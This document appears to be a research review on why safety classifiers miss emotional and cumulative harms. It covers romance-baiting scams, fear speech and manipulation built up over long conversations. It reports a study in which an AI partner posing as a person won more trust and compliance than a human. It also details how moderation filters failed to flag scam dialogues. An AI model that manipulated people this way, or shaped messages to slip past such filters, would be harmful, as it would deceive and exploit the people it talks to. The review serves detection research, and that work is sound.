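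Jigsaw is about to shut down Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the closing date and says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) considers what the closure means for researchers who used Perspective's scores as a measuring instrument. OpenAI still offers its moderation model free. Meta's developer site still listed Llama Guard 4 in its menu in August 2026, as the page for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* shows, although *Life After Llama* reports that Meta has moved away from releasing Llama models for anyone to download.

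### Inside a romance-baiting operation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of these lists on an emotional harm. It studies romance-baiting scams through interviews, an experiment on trust and a test of safety filters.

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, mostly in South-East Asia. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

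The insiders described three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers contact large numbers of strangers, often with a message that seems to have gone to the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the Line stage, they write to the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, building trust and gradually mentioning their own investment success. In the Sinker stage, a senior specialist takes over and steers the victim to a fake trading platform. The platform shows early gains and often allows small withdrawals, and the scammers then press the victim to invest more.

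In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI, reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described an operation that had automated the whole Line stage. One reason was that trafficked workers still cost less than the software.

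If a company's model helps with the first two stages, its filters may process weeks of friendly messages but never the request for money, because a person makes that request later.

### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI model could build the kind of trust that the Line stage depends on. They recruited volunteers, largely from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was a person and the other an AI model, but the volunteers believed both were people. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

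On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The AI partner got 46% of the volunteers to comply, and the human partner got 18%.

The volunteers also rated the AI partner higher on overall trust (p = 0.007, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two partners were equal). The evidence for a gap was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and weaker for reliability (p = 0.076). Volunteers sent the AI partner between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

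The compliance percentages correspond to ten people who agreed to the AI's request and four who agreed to the human's. Every volunteer was paired with both partners, so the strength of this result depends on how many agreed to both requests. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

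The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and they gave different reasons for installing them, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. Agreeing to install a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. The trial is decent evidence that a week of attentive messages from an AI model can build trust and win small favours, but much weaker evidence that AI outperforms a professional scammer.

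### What the filters flagged

For the filter test, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 250 romance-baiting dialogues covering only the Hook and Line stages. Each dialogue lasted seven simulated days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. GPT-4.1 also checked that the dialogues contained the expected tactics, and three human experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, the model wrote 250 tax scams, 250 e-commerce scams, and 250 ordinary chats. The tax scams used urgent and threatening language. In the e-commerce scams, a buyer pretended to have overpaid and pressed the seller to return the difference.

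The researchers ran every turn through Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective. They counted a dialogue as flagged if any of its turns set off the filter.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

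Gressel and colleagues inspected the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and judged every flag to be a false alarm. For instance, OpenAI's tool had classified a message containing the words "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The dialogue did come from a scam, but the message wasn't harassment. OpenAI's 18.8% flag rate therefore doesn't show that its tool recognized some of the scams. The rate is probably partly due to the length of the dialogues, since a filter that checks hundreds of turns has hundreds of chances to make a mistake.

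The tax scams give the clearest evidence that categories matter. Llama Guard, whose category for non-violent crimes mentions scams, flagged 244 of the 250 dialogues. The other two tools have no category that mentions scams and flagged none, even though the dialogues were full of threats and Perspective has a score for threats. The tools also differ in size and training, so categories may not explain the whole difference. Llama Guard's category list is part of its input, so researchers could easily test the effect more directly by deleting the line about non-violent crimes and running the same dialogues again.

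In the romance-baiting result, Llama Guard missed warm messages that contained no overt offence. A missing fraud category cannot explain this, because its list already included scams. A general inability to detect harms that work through emotion cannot explain it either, because Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which relied on fear and urgency. Read literally, its policy does cover the warm messages, since a compliment that prepares someone to be robbed "enables" a crime, but only someone who knows the plan could tell that the compliment serves this purpose.

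Llama Guard may have reacted to pressure to pay rather than to the emotion in any of the three types of scam. The tax and e-commerce scams included that pressure, while the romance-baiting dialogues stopped before the fake investment. The results therefore don't establish that the filter detects fear but misses affection. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need affectionate dialogues that include a request for money, and threatening ones that do not.

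The early messages may not contain anything to detect. The human experts confirmed that the dialogues resembled real scams, but they knew they were reading scam dialogues and were not asked to distinguish them from sincere courtships. If experts could not do that, passing the same messages would be the best decision a filter could make from the text alone.

Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, and its manipulation may be smoother and milder than what real scammers use. The filter test also used different conversations from the seven-day trial, so we don't know whether the filters would have flagged the chats that led ten people to install an app. We can't calculate G, the miss gap at equal effect, from this study because it never measured how the synthetic dialogues affected readers.

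Meta has replaced Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, and Perspective is closing. The third tool, OpenAI's, currently uses a model from September 2024, and its June 2026 documentation still lists no category for fraud, so there is little reason to expect a better result from it today.

### Writing the missing category

Operators can add a manipulation category to some classifiers. Llama Guard's users can rewrite its category descriptions. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) comes with 28 categories, and users can define new ones when they run it. NVIDIA has a 4-billion-parameter model that lets operators "bring their own safety policy".

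A classifier that accepts new rules may still apply them incorrectly. The middle-sized model in *AdaGuard* gave the right verdict 89.3% of the time on one benchmark of user-defined rules and 71.8% on another. Both benchmarks test the behaviour of AI agents, so they give only a rough idea of how well the model would apply a rule about scams.

The wording of the rule also matters. If an operator asked Shieldstral whether a message uses affection to press someone for money, "no" would be the correct answer for every message in the Hook and Line stages. A rule that covered those stages would have to describe a stranger who becomes intimate quickly, hints at wealth and suggests moving to a private app. Some honest people on dating sites do all of these things.

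*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) addresses this by giving GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, the psychologist Monica Whitty's seven-stage account of romance scams. The stages run from the victim's wish for an ideal partner, through grooming and "the sting", to a second round of victimisation. The model assigns each message to a stage and lists warning signs such as urgency or a request for payment. A friendly message can therefore be classified as possible grooming. But the first stage describes nearly everyone who uses a dating app, so a message that fits it is little evidence of a scam.

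General models were already doing well at related tasks in early 2025, when *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that simply asking a general model whether a prompt was harmful worked better than several specialised products. The most relevant test on real scams came in July 2026, in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) built a detector from general models that anyone can download. It keeps a running summary of a conversation and looks for signs such as secrecy, grooming, an inconsistent identity or a request for money.

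The detector's first test used 83 real conversations between a researcher and romance fraudsters who posed as military officers, doctors, oil workers or celebrities. The conversations had a median length of 469 messages, and the test left out everything after the fraud had succeeded or come to light. The detector flagged all 83, and in half of them the first flag came by the sixth turn, long before most of these fraudsters could have asked for money.

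This result suggests that a capable model with the right instructions can find early signs of real romance fraud, which would answer Gressel and colleagues. But all 83 conversations were scams, so a detector that flagged every friendly stranger would also have scored 100%. A flag at turn six could mean that the detector recognised a stock character, such as the lonely officer overseas, or that it flags any friendly stranger. The fraudsters may also have written more crudely than an operation that polishes its messages with ChatGPT.

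A second test included harmless conversations. Adnan and colleagues assembled 150 of them, along with 128 scams of eight types (110 real and 18 written by a language model). The detector caught 126 of the scams and wrongly flagged four of the harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 2.7%. It did very slightly worse without the model-written scams. The part of the system that analyzes the conversation as a whole was responsible for 94 of the 126 detections.

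Only 29 of the scams were romance or romance-baiting scams, and their median lengths were 14 and 17 turns, far shorter than real scams of this kind. The benign conversations were shorter still, with a median of eight turns and a maximum of 32. Most came from public collections of everyday, task-related or empathetic dialogue. The researchers wrote 15 difficult ones themselves, including a genuine fraud alert from a bank and a colleague's legitimate request for gift cards. The test most needed long, sincere romantic conversations between people who had met online.

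Even a false alarm rate of 2.7% would be a problem for a large app. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are scams. At the rates in this test, the detector would catch about 98 of them and also flag about 2,660 innocent conversations, so only one flag in 28 would be right. That might be acceptable for private warnings, which users can ignore, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

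Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, tested models on the more demanding task of telling how far a scam has progressed. They used language models to turn 177,989 reports that people had sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, into 11,573 structured conversations. At each turn, a model had to estimate whether the scammer was about to move to the final stage, such as asking for payment.

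The researchers scored the models with AUC, which here is roughly the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a turn close to the final stage than to one further away. Random guessing scores 50%. Four general models with no training on the task scored between 63% and 70%. A baseline that used only the turn number scored 78%, higher than all four. BERT, a small and much older language model, reached 83% after training on examples.

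One result favoured the general models. With every method set to a 10% false alarm rate, Grok 4.1 Fast raised the alarm about two turns before the final stage, compared with about one and a half for BERT. Every conversation in PreScam was a scam, so the benchmark does not test whether models can tell scams from innocent chats. The general models it tested date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better. The researchers also removed any scammer's action that they could not link to a psychological technique, which probably took out much of the small talk that makes up the Line stage.

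The results from Adnan's detector and from PreScam are compatible, because a model may detect a romance scam early and still predict poorly when the request for money will come. Early detection matters more for warning the user.

The other reason fixed lists persist is that reading a policy for every message takes computing power. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a classifier that learns its policy during training instead of reading one for each message. On its developers' own benchmark, it beat seven open models that used about 2 to 14 times as much computing power. Developers have to retrain such a classifier to add a harm.

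### Legal and company definitions

An operator writing a policy on manipulation might look to the law for a definition. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not mention loneliness, although the first ban could still cover a lonely victim.

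Like G, this definition depends on what happens to the person, so a classifier given Article 5 as its policy could not reliably determine whether a text met the definition.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation in terms of strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A single romance scam would not meet this definition, but a model that could run many thousands of them might.

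In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale.

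Thresholds of this kind apply to a model's abilities, which a company can test before release. They do not require a filter to have a category for manipulative messages, so a company whose framework covers manipulation may still offer developers a filter that cannot score it.

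## Fear and grievance expressed in civil language

Nearly every list of harm categories includes hate, which should cover content that turns people against a religious or ethnic group. But a classifier that has learned to recognise hate by its hostile wording may miss fear speech, which is meant to make people fear a target group and often contains no insults. For example, a post might calmly warn that a minority is having too many children, or list crimes by immigrants and ask why the police do nothing.

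### How hostile words become a toxicity score

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have rated for rudeness and hostility. The simplest kind gives every word a weight and adds the weights up:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)))

Here b is a starting value, and each w is the weight of one word in the text. Training raises the weights of words that appear mostly in comments rated as toxic. Suppose b is −2, "lying" has a weight of 1, "pigs" has a weight of 3, and all other words have a weight of 0. A comment that calls a group "lying pigs" scores 0.88. "Soon they will outnumber us, and our daughters won't be safe" scores 0.12, which is also the score of a remark about the weather.

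Modern classifiers use context, so they can tell whether "pigs" means a farmer's animals or is an insult. But they learn from the same kind of ratings, so they can still come to rely on insults to detect harm.

Relying on particular words also causes false alarms. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though only half were hateful.

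### Fear speech on WhatsApp and Gab

*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of fear speech. It used 2.7 million text messages collected from more than 5,000 public political WhatsApp groups in India between August 2018 and August 2019. Annotators read 4,782 different messages that mentioned Muslims and labelled 1,142 of them as fear speech. One message falsely claimed that Iran had broken away from India in 1378, warned that three Indian states would soon be Islamic too, and urged Hindus to share it.

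Perspective, the toxicity tool that Jigsaw is about to close, gave the fear speech an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for hateful posts about Muslims from another dataset. This gap is hard to interpret because the 155 hateful posts came from Twitter, while the WhatsApp messages averaged about 500 words. Stronger evidence is that existing tools could hardly identify the fear speech. A list of hateful words used in India achieved a macro F1 of 0.53 and a hate speech model 0.49, while random guessing would have scored a little under 0.5.

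A second study, *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2023), used about 10,000 annotated posts from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Roughly 1,800 of them contained fear speech and 4,000 contained hate speech. Perspective gave hate speech an average score of 0.69, fear speech 0.51 and normal posts 0.47, so fear speech scored much closer to normal posts than to hate speech. *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (2024) reports a similar gap between fear speech and hate speech with another toxicity tool, Detoxify, which gave them average scores of 0.46 and 0.65.

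The miss rate can't be calculated from these averages alone, because it also depends on how widely the scores vary and where an operator sets the threshold. The normal posts on Gab may also have been unusually heated, since the researchers used keywords to find posts likely to contain fear or hate. Still, an operator who set Perspective's threshold low enough to catch most of the fear speech would probably have flagged many normal posts too.

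People also found fear speech hard to identify. The annotators of the Gab posts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30. This measure compares how much annotators disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0.30 means the annotators disagreed 70% as much as people labelling at random. Four trained annotators agreed more on an initial set of 1,000 posts, with an alpha of 0.51, so training helps, but the category remains vague.

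Uncertain labels limit how well any classifier can do. The best model that Saha and colleagues built for the Gab posts had a macro-F1 of 0.63, and including an estimate of the emotions in each post had raised that score by only 0.01. For the WhatsApp messages, the best purpose-built model was right about only 51% of the messages it flagged as fear speech. In a sample of its errors, the researchers found some cases where it had detected the mention of Muslims but not the fear.

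In the Gab study, Saha and colleagues also ran their model on 191,666 posts from 73 white supremacist pages on Facebook, which had strict rules against hate speech. It marked about 10,000 posts as fear speech and 196 as hate speech. The counts are rough because the model was trained on Gab posts and made many mistakes, but they fit the idea that moderation had removed the insults and left most of the frightening posts in place.

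### Followers, reposts and belief

Fear speech seems to reach more people than hate speech. Saha and colleagues compared 479 Gab users who posted unusually large amounts of fear speech with 483 who posted unusually large amounts of hate speech. The fear speech group had more followers, held more central positions in the network, and drew reposts from more users who never posted fear or hate speech themselves.

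But only about 4% of the fear speech group's posts (104,000 of 2.6 million) were fear speech, so their other posts may explain much of their popularity. They also followed more people, which may have gained them followers in return.

Comparing individual posts is more informative. For the 179 normal users who followed at least one person from each group, fear speech made up about 1.5% of the posts they received and hate speech about 2%. Yet they reposted an average of 1.10 fear speech posts each, compared with 0.28 hate speech posts.

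Ordinary users were more willing to pass on fear speech, but that doesn't show it changed their minds. People often pass on what they already believe, and those who join a network like Gab may already have many of its members' fears. Measuring persuasion would have required a control group.

Saha and colleagues came closer to testing belief with 100 pairs of posts, each containing one example of fear speech and one of hate speech. Nine people judged each pair, and in 69 pairs most of them believed the fear speech more. However, many hateful posts are just insults and make no claim that a reader could believe. The test also did not measure anyone's views before and after reading, or compare fear speech with a calm argument for the same conclusion.

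In the Indian study's survey of WhatsApp users, those who had posted fear speech, or belonged to groups where others had posted it, seemed more likely to believe statements taken from it. The survey had only 119 respondents, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who already hold such beliefs may also be the ones who join those groups.

### Grievance, belonging and the search for significance

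Research on radicalisation suggests why civil posts about threats and injustice might matter. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe several ways people come to support or commit political violence. Some have a personal grievance, such as the police killing a relative. Others are angry about harm to a group they identify with, even if they haven't suffered themselves. Many join a radical group because a friend, partner or relative already belongs, and it then becomes the centre of their social life.

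Arie Kruglanski, a critic of two-route models of persuasion, and his colleagues argue that many extremists are searching for significance. Humiliation, discrimination or failure leaves them feeling worthless. They adopt an ideology in which fighting for a cause restores their worth, and a network of fellow believers confirms it. On this account, an extremist message can work through both feeling and argument, by arousing or exploiting a sense of humiliation and then giving reasons to use violence.

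Much of the evidence for these theories comes from interviews, case histories and surveys. In a study of about 1,500 people who had committed ideological crimes in the United States, Kruglanski and colleagues found that those who had suffered failures at work or in relationships were more likely to have used violence. The study compared violent extremists with non-violent ones, so it doesn't show why people become extremists. Very few of the millions of people who experience humiliation turn to violence.

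The evidence that content itself radicalises people is weaker still. A 2022 review by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues found correlations of a little over 0.2 between exposure to radical content online and radical attitudes or behaviour. This may be because people with extreme views look for extreme content. In the few experiments, the average effect of media exposure on attitudes was very small and may have been zero. But these experiments couldn't reproduce months of immersion in an extremist forum, and a small average could hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

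Saha and colleagues cite two experiments on fear of death. In one, Iranian students became more sympathetic to a supporter of suicide bombing after thinking about their own deaths. In the other, thinking about death raised support for a fictional charismatic leader eightfold. But the participants did not read fear speech, and researchers in Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce another well-known effect of thinking about death.

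A list of attacks on a community could be recruitment material, a news report or a complaint to a human rights body. A classifier that flagged every civil expression of grievance would silence many people who have good reason to complain.

### When fear takes the form of an argument

Fear speech often takes the form of a step-by-step argument. One Gab user wrote that hundreds of South Americans were marching through Mexico to the US border and that nobody was stopping them. The user called this a threat to national security and concluded that the army should use force if necessary. The post contains no insults, but it is plainly meant to frighten people. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) likewise describes fear speech as often "framed as reasoned or cautionary discourse".

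A single word can add to both the fear and the argument. *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026) gives the example "Refugees are going to destroy our country again". The word "again" implies, without evidence, that refugees have destroyed the country before.

Shankaran and colleagues found only three works that studied fear speech directly, but identified 37 datasets that could help others study it. They also point out that anti-smoking campaigns use fear but are not hate speech. An annotator can judge whether a message is meant to frighten people, but it is much harder to observe whether it does.

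This makes G, the miss gap at equal effect, hard to apply, because a post like the one about the border belongs in both the emotional and argumentative groups. If toxicity tools rely on hostile wording, they should also produce a different pattern from the one G measures. They are good at catching angry insults, which are emotional, but they should miss civil posts, whether frightening or coolly reasoned.

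*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) is a benchmark of 4,745 texts that present a hostile view of a group as a calm argument based on shared values such as public safety or tradition. Specialised hate detectors, general language models and safety classifiers all did worse on these texts than on open hostility. Detection improved considerably when the researchers supplied some of the argument's unstated steps.

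The calm argument in these texts made the hostility hard to detect. Some of the drop may come from how Su and colleagues built the benchmark, since they kept only texts that had passed a safety filter. They also did not measure how the texts affected readers.

### Tests of moderation tools on implicit hate

Implicit hate conveys hostility through stereotypes, irony or hints. It overlaps with fear speech but is distinct. Hartmann and colleagues tested how often moderation services missed implicit hate. The table compares their results for Civil Comments, a dataset of mostly explicit hate, with those for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on implicit hate and stereotypes.

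| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | False alarm rate on the implicit set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Amazon | 8.1% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google | 1.8% | 22.4% | 50.3% |

All five services missed more of the implicit hate. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as text length, so implicitness may not explain the whole difference. Google's miss rates were low, but it also flagged half of the harmless texts.

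The threshold was part of the problem. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time, so its scores contained useful information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

These tests ended in August 2024, just before OpenAI introduced its current moderation model. A year later, *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) combined ten human-labelled datasets and reported a macro F1 of 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Neither tool flagged a post saying female football commentators could not be trusted.

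A classifier might also learn from the combined dataset that emotion is harmless. The dataset includes 48,823 Reddit comments from a collection labelled for emotions such as anger and fear, and Machlovi and colleagues marked all of them as safe. These comments make up 38% of the safe examples used for training. Marking them as safe is reasonable, since most emotional comments hurt nobody. But the training data contains many emotional comments marked as safe and few, if any, examples of emotional manipulation marked as unsafe.

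### Whether general language models do better

General-purpose models are now good at recognising hate speech overall. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label 7,838 texts that language models had written about different groups. It caught 92% of the hateful texts, and 82% of the texts it marked as hateful really were. The best specialised detector did equally well on F1, which combines these two measures.

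Becker and colleagues did not separate civil texts from hostile ones, and much text of this kind is profane, so we can't tell from their result how many civil but frightening posts GPT-5-mini would catch. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) still describes implicit hate as far harder to detect than explicit hate. According to *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), methods that use large language models improve detection of the more complex cases by identifying the target and explaining the hidden meaning. They also cost more and sometimes produce made-up information.

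The most detailed results by type of content come from propaganda research. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave models whole news articles and asked which of 14 techniques each article used. The table shows the F1 scores of two models for eight of the techniques.

| Technique | Gemini Flash 2.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded language | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Name-calling | 0.82 | 0.82 |
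| Flag-waving (appeals to group feeling) | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Oversimplification | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Whataboutism | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The models were better at identifying techniques that rely mainly on feeling than those that rely mainly on faulty reasoning, the opposite of what we would expect if general models missed emotional appeals. But F1 tends to be higher for common techniques, and loaded language is the most common in this collection. If it appeared in 90% of articles, a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.95. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Most importantly, a model can recognise an appeal to fear and still judge the article harmless.

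Earlier work also found no general weakness in detecting appeals to fear. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), GPT-4 was better than an older specialised model at finding them, although no general model beat the best specialised system overall. Small classifiers can also learn to detect propaganda techniques. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes six small classifiers, each trained to find one technique in single sentences, including one for appeals to fear and one for loaded language. Their average F1 was 0.82.

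Extremist material poses a separate problem because groups develop vocabularies that outsiders do not understand. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested seven general models on language from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. The best model identified the groups' terms with an F1 of 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. Llama 3.3 misinterpreted a coded reference to mass murder as a description of emotional distress.

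The model correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when given only the word, and 90.3% when also given instructions and ten posts that used the word. A classifier that checks one post at a time may therefore miss a threat that it could detect with more context. De Kock and colleagues also trained a smaller model on posts from the forums, which improved its performance on two tests of radical content by 3.6 and 5.2 points. Training on one ideology also helped the model detect another.

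General models probably catch more fear speech than toxicity tools do, since they can follow an argument and identify its target. But no published test seems to have evaluated the newest models on fear speech, and none appears to separate emotional from argumentative extremist propaganda. *XGUARD* (2025), a set of 3,840 prompts about extremism, puts emotional content and disinformation in a single propaganda category. It also tests whether models will write such material, including recruitment messages, rather than whether they can detect it.

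A better test would present the same claim about the same group in four ways: as a civil argument, a civil appeal to fear, an insulting argument and an insulting appeal to fear. If a classifier missed both civil versions equally often, its weakness would be that it relies on hostile wording. If it missed the civil appeal to fear more often than the civil argument, and readers responded equally to both, the classifier would be giving too little weight to emotion.

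## Harm that builds up over a conversation

A frightening post about a minority contains most of what a classifier needs to judge it, but a manipulative relationship may never produce a single message that does. Suppose someone writes, over two months, "You can tell me anything", "Your sister doesn't understand you the way I do", "Let's keep this between us" and "Skip dinner with them and call me instead". A loving partner might send any of these. They look more like manipulation if similar messages arrive every day, the requests keep growing, and the recipient has stopped seeing friends.

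Grooming means winning someone's trust to exploit them later. Dependence means a person can no longer cope or make decisions without a particular companion, and isolation means losing contact with the people who might object. All three are changes in a relationship over time, so a classifier that scores each message separately cannot measure them.

### Three ways to score a conversation

An operator who has a score for every message still needs a rule for the conversation as a whole. A simple one is to flag the conversation if any message crosses the threshold. If each harmless message has a chance p of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n messages is

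P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message, a ten-message chat has about a 1% chance of being falsely flagged. For a friendly conversation with no manipulation that runs for a week at 40 messages a day, or 280 messages, the chance is about 24% (1 − 0.999^280). To reduce that to 1%, the operator would need a classifier that raised only one false alarm in about 28,000 messages.

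The formula assumes that messages are independent, meaning that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. In practice, false alarms cluster, because someone who jokes about murder once will probably do it again. The same number of false alarms is then spread over fewer conversations, so the true figure would be below 24%.

This rule can also make a useless classifier look good. If researchers test it on long scams and short harmless chats, it will flag a larger share of the scams even if it picks messages at random. A false alarm rate of about 0.07% per message would be enough to produce the 18.8% of romance-baiting dialogues that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

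Another rule is to average the scores. This prevents long conversations from being flagged by chance, but it hides rare events. If 279 messages score 0.02 and one threat scores 0.95, the average is only 0.023. Averaging works better for mild, constant pressure. If every message scored 0.10, none would come near a threshold of 0.5, but the average would be five times the normal 0.02. But if a groomer's compliments score the same as anyone else's, the average will be normal.

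The third option is to give a model judge the whole conversation and ask for one verdict. The table shows what each rule should do with four invented conversations of 280 messages.

| Conversation | Flag if any message crosses the threshold | Average the scores | Judge the whole conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One explicit threat among friendly messages | Flagged | Missed | Probably flagged |
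| Slight pressure in every message | Missed, except by chance | Flagged, if the cutoff is low | Depends on the judge |
| Ordinary messages that add up to isolation | Missed, except by chance | Missed | Depends on the judge |
| A sincere romance | Flagged up to a quarter of the time | Passed | Depends on the judge |

Only the judge has access to the order of the messages, and in the scam detector built by Adnan and colleagues, the part that analysed the whole conversation made most of the detections. But reading the whole conversation takes a lot of computation, and a verdict at the end comes too late to warn anyone. A judge that instead reread the conversation every day for a week, with a 2% false alarm rate each time, could flag up to 13% of harmless conversations if its daily verdicts were independent.

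### How well models detect manipulation

Yuxin Wang and colleagues released MentalManip, an early dataset for this task, in 2024. It contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, labelled for whether one character manipulates another, which technique they use and which vulnerability they exploit. The models of the time did poorly, and training them on existing datasets about toxicity and mental health did not solve the problem. Jiayuan Ma and colleagues later reduced the number of missed cases by having a model first work out what each speaker intended. A later dataset, MultiManip, added 220 dialogues from reality television, each with several speakers.

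These datasets test short exchanges. A screenwriter has to make manipulation clear to an audience within a scene, so a model's results on these datasets are weak evidence of whether it would notice manipulation developing over two months.

More recent tests suggest that model judges can be too suspicious. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) tested judges on five kinds of harm, including mental manipulation, which it defines as influencing someone through deceptive, coercive or psychologically exploitative strategies. For each kind, the test used 200 chatbot answers that people had labelled harmful and 200 they had labelled safe. The table gives the results for manipulation, with false alarm rates calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

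| Judge | Manipulative answers flagged | Safe answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 95% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 48% |
| Qwen-Plus | 99% | 64% |

A list of manipulative keywords made no false alarms but caught only 14% of the manipulative answers. Having a second judge review the first one's verdict reduced the false alarm rates to between 34% and 53%. A debate between two models, one arguing that the answer was risky and the other that it was safe, raised them. With Qwen-Plus, the debate method flagged 90% of the safe answers.

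The judges clearly detected manipulation, but nearly perfect detection means little when a judge also flags about half of the harmless answers. DialogGuard was tested on single answers, so these results do not show how the judges would handle a long conversation.

In *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025), the models erred in the other direction. The benchmark has 401 examples, each with a harmful answer and a safe alternative. Six models had to decide whether the harmful answer was safe and name the kind of harm. All six did worse on harm to autonomy (undermining a person's control over their choices through deception or coercive persuasion) than on emotional harm (causing distress or fear). On average, they got about 71% right for autonomy and about 82% for emotional harm.

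Emotional manipulation can belong to either category. A message that makes someone feel loved while steering their decisions may be harder to recognise than one that makes them miserable. But each category has only about 60 examples, so a few unusually difficult ones could explain much of the gap. The models classified only harmful answers, so their false alarm rate can't be calculated, and a model that flags answers as readily as Luo's judges did would have had an advantage.

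The models also scored poorly, between 63 and 76 out of 100, at predicting how harm would develop over time. But the benchmark compared their predictions with those of a formula whose weights 12 experts had agreed on, not with what happened to real people. A low score therefore means that a model's predictions differed from the formula's, which may be wrong.

### When people disagree about the answer

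Models and people may disagree partly because people disagree with each other. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) studied AI agents that help one person manipulate another in *Agentic Relationship Harm*. Half of their 110 prompts came from would-be manipulators, such as someone asking for help keeping another person "emotionally hooked". The other half came from possible victims, such as someone asking whether it was safe to move to a private app.

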